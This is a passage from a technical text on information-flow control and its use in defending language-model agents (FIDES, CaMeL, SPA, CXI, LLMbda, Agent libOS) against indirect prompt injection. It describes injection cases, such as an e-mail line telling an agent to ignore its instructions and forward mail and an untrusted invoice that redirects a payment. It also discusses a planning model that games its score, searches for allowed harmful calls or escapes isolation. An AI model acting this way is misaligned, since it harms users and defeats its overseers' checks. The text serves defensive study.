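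The size of an impact set can be a misleading measure of influence. If the model may add any one of 1,000 comments that the gate ignores, the sets for the vent grow from five and three outputs to 5,000 and 3,000, but the model has as much influence over the vent as before. The number of different sets is a better measure, since it equals the number of results the model can bring about. A result with a small set is also no harder for an optimizer to reach, since a single number is enough to open the vent or to close it.

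### A copied bid

A test may accept a value that came from the wrong source. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Both trust the auctioneer, and each bid is labelled so that nobody may read it unless Alice and Bob both agree. Alice bids 100.

1. The auctioneer endorses Alice's bid, so that she can no longer change it alone, and broadcasts it in a form that Bob cannot read.
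2. Bob sets his own bid to Alice's bid plus 1.
3. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
4. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, 100 and 101, and Bob wins.

Robust declassification permits the last step because both bids are trusted by then. The type system also permits the copying, since the two bids have the same secrecy label and Alice's bid never reaches a less secret variable. Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without seeing Alice's bid.

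Kanniwadi and Myers call this mauling, which means changing a value in a way that depends on data one may be unable to read. In practice, some encryption schemes let an outsider apply a known change to a message without decrypting it, and a Unix program with permission to write a file but not to read it can blank out the file's first page.

Transparent endorsement prevents the attack by forbidding a program from endorsing data whose supplier could not have read it. Apart from a clause that excludes trivial comparisons, the definition is the four-run formula for robust declassification with secrets and attacks swapped. Let run(v, w) be the run with secret v and attack w, and let ≈_T compare runs only on their trusted data.

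```
for all secrets v and v', and all attacks w and w':
   if   run(v, w) ≈_T run(v, w')
   then run(v', w) ≈_T run(v', w')
```

In the auction, the secret is Alice's bid and the trusted data includes the auctioneer's record of Bob's bid.

| | Bob writes 101 | Bob writes Alice's bid plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice bids 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Alice bids 200 | 101 | 201 |

Bob's two strategies have the same effect when Alice bids 100 and different effects when she bids 200. The secret therefore influences what the auctioneer endorses, and the program violates the formula.

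To fix the auction, Cecchetti and colleagues change the labels so that only Alice can read her bid and only Bob can read his. The type system then rejects the copying step, because it would put Alice's secret into a variable that Bob can read. The original label let Bob's bid contain information that Bob could not see, though it looked safer because neither bidder alone could read either bid.

A password checker can have the same flaw. Older type systems accept a checker that labels the visitor's guess as secret. Faulty or malicious code can then pass in the stored password as the guess and log in a visitor who doesn't know it. A rule that the visitor must be able to read the guess prevents this.

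Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. It must allow programs to use both, because a properly endorsed bid should affect what the auctioneer later announces. It requires that if two attacks lead to the same endorsed values, they also affect the next release in the same way, and it places a corresponding restriction on how secrets can influence endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that, in any program their type system accepts, data that an attacker can influence but not read never affects anything public or trusted.

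When Kanniwadi and Myers compare real and ideal attackers, the properties differ only in what the ideal attacker may do.

| Property | May the ideal attacker read public data? | May it change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes | No |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Yes, with values of its own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Yes, with values of its own |

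Kanniwadi and Myers's definition and the 2017 one both reject the original auction, but they differ on a version that always returns 0. The 2017 definition still rejects it because the program runs an endorse operation on a copied bid. Kanniwadi and Myers's definition accepts it because the copied bid affects nothing anyone can observe.

For AI outputs, transparent endorsement stops a model from relaying data that it cannot read. Suppose a model fills in a company's tender for a contract, using software that lets it refer to files by name without opening them. The model could enter "the amount in the rival's sealed quote, less 1 per cent". The gate would receive a number, and a test for a reasonable price would probably accept it. Transparent endorsement would reject it because the model couldn't have read the quote.

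The rule doesn't stop a model that has read the quote from using the number, but it may still protect the quote from other people who influenced the output. Suppose a model reads a confidential fault report and a stranger's e-mail, then drafts a reply. The stranger may have influenced the draft but cannot read the report, so nonmalleable information flow forbids the program to endorse or declassify the draft. If only the model had influenced the draft, the program could endorse it, because the model has read everything in it.

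### Leaks through stopping

The 2017 definition of nonmalleable information flow covers programs that finish, but an attacker can also learn something when a program stops making progress. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* uses the example of a phone app that shows nearby attractions on a map. The code that draws the map comes from the app's developer, whom the phone's owner does not trust. It may use the phone's exact location but may send only the region to the developer's server.

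The app can hang for several reasons. Poor signal may stop the phone from finding its location, which reveals a little to the server about where the phone is. The server may fail to respond, which reveals nothing. The drawing code may loop forever whenever the phone is at a particular address, so the app's silence reveals to the server that the phone is there. If the phone restarts the app after each hang, each run can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, and twenty answers could pick out one location among about a million.

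The usual definitions of noninterference either allow all leaks through this channel or forbid them all. Allowing them permits the malicious loop, while forbidding them severely restricts ordinary loops and would make the app unusable, because even poor signal would count as a violation. The paper identifies the difference between the two definitions as a separate property, leakage-free progress, which requires that the events an observer has already seen determine whether another event will follow.

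The paper then allows limited exceptions through an operation called pdown, which declassifies or endorses the fact that a piece of code has finished. The compiler permits pdown only if everyone who could influence whether the code finishes could also read what its finishing reveals.

| Code that might hang | Who could make it hang? | Does hanging reveal the location? | Is pdown allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
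| Finding the phone's location | Nobody hostile | Yes, a little | Yes |
| Drawing code that loops over a public list | The developer | No | Yes |
| Drawing code that loops depending on the location | The developer | Yes | No |

An algorithm can insert these operations automatically whenever a secure placement exists, and otherwise it reports failure. Proofs checked in Rocq confirm that the type system enforces the property. To keep the proofs manageable, the small language they cover leaves out ordinary declassification and endorsement of data. The property covers whether the next event happens but not when, so a program could still leak information through its response time.

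So for a gate, silence counts as an output. If the greenhouse model writes nothing, the vent stays as it was, so the model can cause three results instead of two. If the model has also read something confidential, a neighbour who can see the vent may learn something about it when the vent doesn't move. A time limit in trusted code keeps the program from waiting forever, but whether the limit expires still depends on the model.

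### Values chosen for an untested effect

Nonmalleable information flow greatly reduces what an attacker can do. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that, in a program their type system accepts, any attack is equivalent to one by an attacker that can only supply values at endorse statements and read results at declassify statements. A reviewer can therefore check only those lines. But the attacker may still supply any value it likes, as long as it does not maul data that it cannot read.

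A checked endorsement limits this choice only by what it tests. The program for changing a password compares a guess with the old password and, if they match, endorses both the guess and the new password. It doesn't check the new password, so an AI assistant that knows the old one can set the new one to something as weak as 1234.

The dated request has a similar gap. Suppose a model prepares a company's report for its bank, using sales figures from the server with the embargo. The old figures are better than the new ones, and the company scores the model on how healthy the business looks. At 14:00, two hours after the embargo ended, the model asks for the figures as of 11:00. That time is in the past, so the request passes the test. The model wrote the time itself, so the endorsement is transparent. The program finishes normally, and the bank receives outdated figures.

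The test keeps the new data from coming out early, as intended, but it doesn't check whether the figures suit the report. The model could even get the old figures by failing the test, since a request dated tomorrow also returns them. The server could rule this out by using its own clock to decide which figures to return, but then the model's date would have no effect.

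## An agent that may pass one bit from an untrusted e-mail

A server can check a date against its own clock before trusting it, but there is no comparable test for an e-mail written in ordinary prose. Language-model agents often read such text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that, for example, read a mailbox or change a calendar. When the model requests a tool call, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

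*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize recent e-mails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One e-mail contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top e-mail in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and this line as one stretch of text and may follow either. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it or add classifiers that look for it, but these measures only make it succeed less often.

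### Labels and hidden text

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that relies on information-flow labels. Every message in the context has a label for integrity and confidentiality, and the context's label combines these labels. Since nobody can tell which parts of the context shaped a model's output, the output gets the label of the whole context.

Before each tool call, trusted code checks the labels against a policy, which can contain two rules:

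- The integrity rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and the values passed to it are trusted.
- The reader rule allows a call to send data only if everyone who will receive the data may read it.

Costa and colleagues note that enforcing the integrity rule without the reader rule gives a form of robust declassification. The agent can send secrets out, but only when no outsider has influenced the decision to send them.

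With labels alone, the agent would become useless after reading its first e-mail, because the untrusted text would taint the context and the integrity rule would then block every consequential call. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to forward three e-mails to a colleague, the model can request a message containing `emails_0`, and trusted code inserts the text. The model chooses the tool and the recipient without seeing the untrusted text.

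A model has to read an e-mail to summarize it. FIDES gives this job to a second, isolated model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. The e-mail can still cause the isolated model to write an empty summary, but it can't make the agent send the summary to somebody else.

### From e-mail to calendar

Some tasks depend on what the e-mails say. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to read the top three e-mails, check whether any requests a meeting and, if so, create a calendar event. The planning model, which chooses the tool calls, needs the answer before it can choose the next call.

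FIDES lets the agent learn only one bit from an untrusted e-mail. The planning model sends the isolated model a question and an output schema, which specifies the form of the answer. Constrained decoding then prevents the isolated model from producing anything that doesn't fit the schema. If the schema requires a Boolean (true or false), the answer cannot contain an instruction to forward the mailbox.

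The type of the answer becomes part of its label. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can hold.

```
bool  ⊑  enum["a", "b", "c"]  ⊑  string
```

A Boolean has two possible values, the enumeration in the middle has three, and a string can be any text. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the lower integrity and the larger type. Ignoring confidentiality, the labels in the meeting example change as follows.

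| Step | Label of the result | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted | Trusted |
| A tool reads three e-mails into a variable | Untrusted, string | Trusted |
| The isolated model answers whether there is a meeting request | Untrusted, bool | Trusted |
| The planning model reveals the answer, "true" | Untrusted, bool | Untrusted, bool |
| The isolated model extracts the meeting's details into a variable | Untrusted, record of details | Untrusted, bool |
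| The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable | Decision: untrusted, bool | Untrusted, bool |

A policy that requires a trusted decision blocks the last call. A more permissive policy can allow a decision labelled "untrusted, bool" and still block one labelled "untrusted, string", the label it would have if the planning model had revealed the e-mails themselves. Accepting the Boolean is an endorsement, which Costa and colleagues justify by arguing that one Boolean is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection.

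The endorsement limits the e-mails' influence on the planning model's choices. Let A(a, s) be the isolated model's answer when the e-mails are a and the trusted variables start in state s, and let N(a, s) be the tool that the planning model calls next. If the answer is all that it has learned from the e-mails, and both models are deterministic, then

```
for all e-mails a and b, and all trusted states s:
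   if A(a, s) = A(b, s)   then   N(a, s) = N(b, s)
```

This policy has the same form as delimited release adapted to influence, except that a language model computes the function that sorts the inputs into classes. A stranger can therefore write an e-mail that causes the isolated model to answer "true" when there is no request, but the e-mails can have only two possible effects on the next call.

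The formula covers only the choice of call. The date, time and guests of the new event all come from the e-mail, so a stranger who obtains a "true" can choose them. To limit the e-mail's influence to one bit, the policy must also require these details to come from a trusted source. The user could supply them by asking, "If Alice accepts, book Friday at 3 pm with her." The calendar is then the designated variable, and Alice's e-mail can only determine whether that one event appears in it.

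In terms of Sabelfeld and Sands's four questions, FIDES is strict about what may pass (a value of a permitted type) and where (through the isolated model and the policy check). As for who, the sender can influence the isolated model's answer but not the question it is asked, at least until the planning model has seen an earlier answer. The basic design has no rule about when, although Costa and colleagues say the policy could also check the history of calls. In the runtime system for agents described in *Agent libOS* (2026), a release of secrets is valid only once and is tied to a particular actor, destination, content and version of the policy.

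### What Costa and colleagues proved and tested

For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It requires the operations on any one path through the agent's run to produce the same public data from any two starting states with the same public data, but it doesn't compare different paths. The three-line program that revealed whether a secret number was odd satisfies explicit secrecy, because each path writes a constant into the public variable. An observer who sees which tools an agent calls may therefore learn something about its secrets. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

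FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. The attacker knows which tools the agent has and plants instructions in the data the tools return. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on.

The checks make the agent less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, using OpenAI's o1 model, which did better than GPT-4o under the policy.

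| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent, policy enforced | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Some of the failures are intentional. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids.

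These results support the hidden variables and the policy checks, but not the one-bit endorsement, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested. They considered it unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks. The tested policy was also looser than the integrity rule. For payments, it checked the decision to pay but not the account number, so a trusted decision could send money to an account named in an untrusted invoice.

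Costa and colleagues were also generous in what they labelled as trusted. They marked a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the amounts of bank transactions counted as trusted. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. In a real bank account, anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount.

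*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES by giving the planning model the policy and letting it request the user's endorsement of a piece of text. With o3-mini, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without human help rose from 50.1 to 59.1 per cent. In the paper's example, an e-mail lists ten things to do, and the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten tool calls. But the endorsement covers the whole e-mail, so it would also cover an eleventh item that the user failed to notice.

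### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, also separates a planning model from an isolated one. Its planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs and never sees the results. The meeting request might become

```
emails  := read_emails(3)
meeting := isolated_model("Is there a meeting request?", emails, bool)
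if meeting then
   set_event(isolated_model("Extract the details", emails, event))
```

The e-mails determine which branch runs, but they cannot add a line to the program. A planning model in FIDES can reveal a variable and plan again, but this taints its context. CaMeL doesn't allow this, so it cannot handle a to-do list whose items determine which tools the agent needs.

CaMeL attaches permissions, called capabilities, to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. A policy for the payment tool could require the account number to come from the user, which would stop the fraudulent invoice. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that such policies can express conditions that a simple order of labels cannot, but that the guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being written correctly.

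Kolluri and colleagues report that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30 per cent. The loss was far greater when Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested an adaptation of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They used 65 tasks in which a malicious instruction was disguised as a necessary step. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 18.5 per cent of the tasks. An unprotected agent completed 95.4 per cent, but 46.2 per cent of the attacks hijacked it at least once in three runs.

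### Values of the right type

Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent into a harmful branch. In one of Costa and colleagues' recorded runs, the user asks the agent to book a hotel if the hotel's rating is above 4. The planning model reveals a variable containing "true" and books the hotel. Anyone who could make the isolated model answer "true" could trigger the booking.

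Types with more possible values give an attacker more influence over what happens. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting whole numbers pass as well as Booleans, because neither can contain a written command. That is a good reason to expect that a number won't hijack the planning model, but an attacker could still change a payment from 90 to 9,000, since both are whole numbers.

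Seip and colleagues built 78 tasks around such substitutions, including e-mail addresses that closely resemble a colleague's. Their agent, SA-CUA, handles them with robust endorsement. A component that never sees the proposed value uses trusted sources, such as the user's contact book, to work out what value to expect, and fixed code compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get a value of their choice accepted. With the same planning model, substitutions succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6 per cent of tasks against the unprotected agent and on none against SA-CUA. The unprotected agent completed 53.4 per cent of the tasks and SA-CUA completed 50.9 per cent.

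The method requires an independent source for comparison, which may not exist. For example, if the user asks for a laptop with a certain feature, the only evidence may be the seller's own description. SA-CUA completed 30.6 per cent of ordinary computer tasks without attacks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the unprotected agent.

### Agents that remember

An agent that keeps data between requests gives an attacker more time. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains the attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday. The attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, because the agent is doing what the user asked.

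In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stored data keeps its labels. For each user request, the planning model writes a complete plan, and trusted code checks every flow in the plan before any tool runs. The planning model sees a description of what an earlier request stored, but not the stored value. When the plan retrieves the account number on Tuesday, the number is still labeled "untrusted", so the check rejects a payment that requires a trusted account.

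Girrens and Wang ran 949 AgentDojo attacks on an agent using GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. With the label checks on, none succeeded on the original benchmark, and 0.2 per cent succeeded on a version that spreads each task over several requests. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on the original benchmark and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on the longer version. The low attack rate on the longer version is weak evidence that the checks stop delayed attacks, because only 0.6 per cent succeeded even without the checks and with stored values visible to the planning model. Girrens and Wang say that the benchmark's attacks hardly test memory.

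SPA makes no exception for small types. A Boolean from an untrusted e-mail is untrusted, and so is everything that happens in a branch that depends on it. If the calendar tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the meeting plan before any e-mail is read. SPA permits no endorsements, so small ones cannot add up.

Repeated one-bit answers can together pass much more than one bit from an untrusted e-mail if the system permits them. In FIDES, the label "untrusted, bool" limits each answer but not the total, because combining two such labels gives "untrusted, bool" again. A planning model that has revealed thirty separate answers therefore has the same label as one that has revealed a single answer, although the thirty answers have more than a billion possible combinations.

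Designers who want to limit the total number of bits have to count them. *L3M* (2026) describes a way to do this for secrets, based on the observation that a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, however much the chooser has read. The system deducts from the agent's budget whenever information crosses a boundary. A version for integrity would deduct one bit for each Boolean revealed, so a budget of ten bits a month would allow at most 1,024 combinations of answers.

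A budget must be large enough for the task. *MNC* (2026) reports tests of cumulative limits on what one agent may disclose to another. Raising the limit to 1.0 on the system's own scale increased task success from 42.1 to 56.7 per cent and leakage to the most successful attacker from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent. Doubling the limit to 2.0 raised leakage to 6.2 per cent without improving success.

### When the planning model is the attacker

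In these defences against prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the agent reads. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. both assume that the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions are trusted. Because the planning model has seen only trusted input, Girrens and Wang give every value it writes into a plan the same label as the user's request.

A payment call counts as trusted if no outsider has influenced it, but it may still not be what the user wanted. If the planning model is an optimizer, it can read only the user's request and still choose a payment that raises its score at the user's expense. An honest model can also misread the request.

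*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes the opposite position and treats the model as untrusted, whether a harmful action results from outside manipulation, a mistake or a misaligned objective. One of its examples is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with no outside attacker directing them, used a shared package service to get around their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

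In FIDES, treating the model as untrusted means adding its label to every decision. Here ⊔ stands for combining labels.

```
label(decision) = label(context) ⊔ label(planning model)
```

If the planning model is untrusted, every decision it makes is untrusted too, even when its context contains only the user's request. The integrity rule then blocks every consequential call, so the engineer has to endorse some of the model's output at a gate.

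The other guarantees depend on who enforces them.

| Guarantee | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail text that stays in a variable cannot affect the choice of the next call | Yes | Trusted code withholds the text |
| Data goes directly only to permitted readers | Yes, if the policy allows no exceptions | Trusted code tracks the labels |
| Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit | Yes, but the planning model can ask many questions | The schema limits each answer |
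| Tool results cannot rewrite a plan that is fixed in advance | Yes | Trusted code executes the plan as written |
| A call with a trusted label serves the user's purpose | No | It relied on the planning model being faithful |

The reader rule needs to apply without exceptions because the policy in Costa and colleagues' tests let some calls break it if the decision came from a trusted context. An e-mail's author would find that exception hard to exploit, but an untrusted planning model could use it to send the payroll to anyone. Even without the exception, the model can signal secrets through which calls it makes and in what order, and explicit secrecy doesn't cover such signals.

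An untrusted planning model could also exploit refusals. When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planning model, which can then try another. This helps an honest model recover from a mistake, but it also lets an optimizer search for a harmful call that the policy allows. SPA avoids this within a request by running the planning model once and ending the request if the plan fails the check. However, the planning model also writes the descriptions attached to stored data, and later runs treat them as trusted, so an optimizer could use them to pass information from one request to later ones.

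The robust endorsement of Seip and colleagues still works in part when the planning model is untrusted. Comparing an address with the user's contact book works no matter who proposed the address. But they also permit the planning model's own knowledge as a source, so an untrusted model could endorse a value it had chosen itself.

Suppose the user has asked an agent to book the Friday meeting if Alice accepts. Trusted code takes the time and the guest from a form the user filled in. The planning model reads Alice's reply and sends the gate a yes or a no, which is its only way to affect the calendar. The meeting is therefore either booked as the user specified or not booked, even if Alice's e-mail contains an injection or the model has an objective of its own. But a model that scores a point for every meeting it books can still send a yes when Alice has declined.

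## A coding agent whose proposals must pass a fixed check

When the user has already filled in the details of a meeting, an agent needs only a yes or a no to book it. An agent that repairs software must also supply details such as which file to change and what to write in it, and it often learns these from text that strangers can edit. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro, describes CXI, a system in which the model proposes an action and trusted code checks each part of the proposal separately before anything runs.

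CXI guards against what Santos-Grueiro calls authority laundering, in which a value that should serve only as evidence comes to control an action. Suppose a company's tests fail and the agent reads the log. The log may show which file caused the failure, but it should not determine whether a manager has approved the repair or which database command the agent runs next.

### Typed releases

A tool call has several fields, such as the tool's name, a file path, an approval and a comment. The policy must assign every field to a class, and the gate rejects any call with an unclassified field. Protected fields determine what the tool does, while data fields hold text that the tool only stores or displays.

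Text that an attacker could have written may reach a protected field only after trusted code turns it into a typed release, a value of a narrow type that is valid for a single named field.

```
untrusted text  →  typed release for field f  →  field f
```

The value might be a file path within the repository, a reference to an approval already on record, or a time interval in a standard format. Free text is treated only as data. The agent can copy a line of the log into a comment, but the copy remains untrusted, and a program that later acts on the comment must treat it that way.

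CXI also tracks what influenced a choice, because a value from a trusted source may be the result of an untrusted decision. For example, the name of a file-writing tool comes from the company's own list, but if text in the log led the model to pick that tool, the choice counts as untrusted. CXI therefore fills in each protected field separately, showing the model only trusted information and the releases valid for that field. Developers who run the model themselves can also block untrusted text inside the model's computation and record that they did so. Those who use a provider's hosted model can control only what they send it.

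### One path from proposal to execution

In a constructed example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's code. The log names the file `src/prices.py`. The policy allows path releases for files in two folders, `src` and `tests`.

1. The model reads the log and proposes `src/../src/prices.py` for the field `file_path`.
2. Trusted code reduces the path to its standard form, `src/prices.py`, and checks that the file exists in the repository and lies in a permitted folder.
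3. The same code issues a release for this path, valid only in the field `file_path`.
4. The gate combines the tool, the path and the model's proposed patch into one record, called a manifest, which is tied to the current state of the repository.
5. Trusted code calculates exactly which files the patch would change and how, and a validator accepts or rejects that change.
6. The gate uses up a single-use permission issued for this manifest, then applies the patch.

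The patch isn't a narrow value, so it needs its own check in step 5. The gate also stops if any part of the manifest changes after validation, so nobody can substitute a different patch or apply the approved one to a different version of the code.

Now suppose an attacker has edited the log to blame `.github/workflows/tests.yml`, a file that controls how the company runs its tests. This is a well-formed path to a real file, so a format check on the tool call would accept it. The policy doesn't allow releases for that folder, so trusted code issues none. The value in `file_path` therefore remains untrusted, and the gate rejects the call.

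The same path can be valid in one field and invalid in another. The release for `src/prices.py` does not let the model put that path in a field that selects which tests to run. The gate also rejects the word "approved" if the model copies it from the log into the approval field, because that field accepts only a reference to a recorded approval.

### What the tests of CXI measured

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks.

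| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The system could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| The output was readable, but the change received no authorization | 61 |
| The authorized change ran, but did not complete the task | 35 |

No action ran without the authority the policy required. The agent completed 58 per cent of the tasks. Of the 266 changes that passed every check, 35 (13 per cent) failed to do what the task asked. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 episodes of AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES, under six conditions. The agents completed 199 of them, and none of the 204 actions that went through the full set of checks lacked authority.

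In one set of 300 adversarial cases, models offered a choice between an authorized and an unauthorized action chose the unauthorized one 196 times. Explaining the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67, and the gate stopped all of those. Checking only the format of tool calls let untrusted text determine a protected field in all 192 test cases. CXI never allowed this and still accepted every harmless action.

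These results depend on the policy, because an action counts as unauthorized only if the policy forbids it. A validator that accepted every path would produce no violations. Santos-Grueiro's audit of the policies for 24 tools initially found 18 problems, such as approvals expressed in ordinary prose and releases that weren't restricted to a particular field. He notes that policies written by other people would need their own review.

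### A theorem about agents

CXI's guarantee relies on the system recording every influence on a protected field. Such tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found an example in CaMeL, the agent that fixes its plan in advance. In simplified form, the program is

```
rich := true;  tmp := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
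if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send_email("rich!")
```

If the secret balance exceeds the threshold, CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret but skips the assignment in the third line, so it never marks `rich`. The last line then sends an e-mail, which reveals that the balance exceeds the threshold. A single-run monitor missed the same kind of implicit flow in the program that tested whether a number was odd.

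Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such errors by proof. A program in this language can send a prompt to a model, run the code the model returns, and open a separate conversation to isolate untrusted text. Every value and conversation carries a label. If a branch that depends on a secret tries to write to a public conversation, the program stops.

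Their main theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Let C be the conversation so far and e the program. Write ~_m for "looks the same to an observer at level m", and let Out_m be the probabilities of the results, as that observer sees them. Then

```
for every level m:
   if   C ~_m C'  and  e ~_m e'
   then Out_m(pc, C, e)  is compatible with  Out_m(pc, C', e')
```

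The results have probabilities because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. If a program sometimes runs forever, the probabilities of its results add up to less than 1. Two sets of probabilities are compatible if some third set, adding up to at most 1, gives every result at least as high a probability as either of them does.

For integrity, the observer sees only trusted values. In this example, an agent reports a trusted verdict, and the table shows the probability of each verdict for two versions of an untrusted log.

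| | Verdict "fixed" | Verdict "not fixed" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Log B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Larger of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

The larger values add up to 1, so the two sets are compatible. If log B instead gave 0.4 and 0.5, the larger values would add up to 1.1, which the theorem rules out. Garby and colleagues also show that two compatible sets can differ by no more than the average chance of never finishing, which is 0.1 here. If the program always finishes, the probabilities must be identical.

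The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, as long as the program endorses nothing. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The proof is about the same interpreter that calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that might behave differently.

### What endorsement does in LLMbda

An agent that never endorses anything could not use a file name from the log, so LLMbda has an endorse operation.

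```
endorse(target, v)  returns the content of v, with the label
   pc ⊔ (integrity of target, secrecy of v)
```

As before, pc is the program-counter label and ⊔ combines labels. The operation can raise the integrity of v but can't make a secret public. Garby and colleagues prove that using it never breaks the guarantee for secrets.

Suppose `path` and `flag` both come from the log, and the target label is trusted. An endorsement has no effect when untrusted data determines whether it runs, because the pc label is then untrusted and so is the result.

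| Expression | Content of the result | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| `endorse(target, path)` | `src/prices.py` | Trusted |
| `if flag then endorse(target, path)` | `src/prices.py` | Untrusted |

Myers and colleagues' type system would reject the conditional version before it ran. LLMbda runs it but leaves the label unchanged, so a tool that requires a trusted path rejects the result. This protection fails if the program has already endorsed `flag`, so Garby and colleagues also describe a version of `endorse` that rejects values the program has endorsed before.

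Endorsement changes only the label, so it would mark the path to the test configuration as trusted just as it would `src/prices.py`. The program has to check the value separately, and the obvious order for the check and the endorsement doesn't work.

```
if path in allowed then endorse(target, path)
```

The condition reads an untrusted value, so the endorsement inside the branch has no effect. Garby and colleagues solve this by endorsing a copy, testing it against a fixed list and releasing it only if it is on the list. Otherwise the program continues with the original, which is still untrusted. A list of n values lets an attacker pass at most log₂ n bits through each endorsement, though Garby and colleagues have not formally proved this bound for their construction.

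Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The planning model practises on invented data, then writes its final program, including any endorsements, before the agent reads any real data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program endorsed the account number from the file, and LLMbda did not limit which account number that could be.

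The low number of successful attacks is weaker evidence that the labels work than it seems, because about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed tool calls that the planned program would never contain. Fixing the program in advance would have stopped those attacks even without the labels. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the tasks when not under attack, compared with 37.5 per cent for CaMeL with its policies on. Part of that gap may come from Randori's less strict policies, and each figure comes from only 16 tasks, run three times.

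### Releases that work once

*Agent libOS* describes a runtime system that can limit a release to one exact message. If an agent wants to send confidential data to a destination that the policy permits only conditionally, the system asks a person to approve that particular message. The approval has a deadline and covers the agent's process, the operation, the destination, the versions of the source files, the current policy and a digital fingerprint of the message.

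If the model changes anything in the message after the approval, even a comma, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system refuses to send it. Sending the approved message uses up the approval. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the system treats the approval as used instead of risking a second copy. The data keeps its confidential label, so the next message needs its own approval.

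*APPA* (2026) applies a similar rule to tool calls that fail a release check. Such a call can go ahead only if a ruling covers its exact text, and each ruling authorizes only one call.

These approvals release secrets but don't endorse any data as trustworthy. In Agent libOS, an operation may require data of a minimum integrity, and permission to send a secret doesn't waive that requirement. A person who approves sending a confidential message therefore hasn't agreed to let the agent act on untrusted text inside it.

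Yingqi Zhang developed Agent libOS and tested it on 33 scripted tasks. The system completed all of them, and none of the 119 effects it produced was unauthorized. Three simpler designs, which deliberately left out some of the checks, each allowed 20 unauthorized effects on the same tasks. The scripts fixed the agent's actions, so the test shows how the checks behave but not how a model would try to get around them.

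Zhang also lists the system's limits. It does not prevent prompt injection from changing the agent's plan, and it cannot stop a recipient from forwarding a message or undo an effect that has already happened. Its records are not protected against tampering by an administrator. Zhang does not claim a general noninterference theorem for the system.

### Choosing between valid proposals

The three systems answer the questions of who, where, when and what in different ways.

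| | CXI | LLMbda calculus | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the release? | Trusted code | Whoever writes the program, if its control path is trusted | A person |
| Where does it happen? | One field of one tool call | At an endorse operation | One registered destination |
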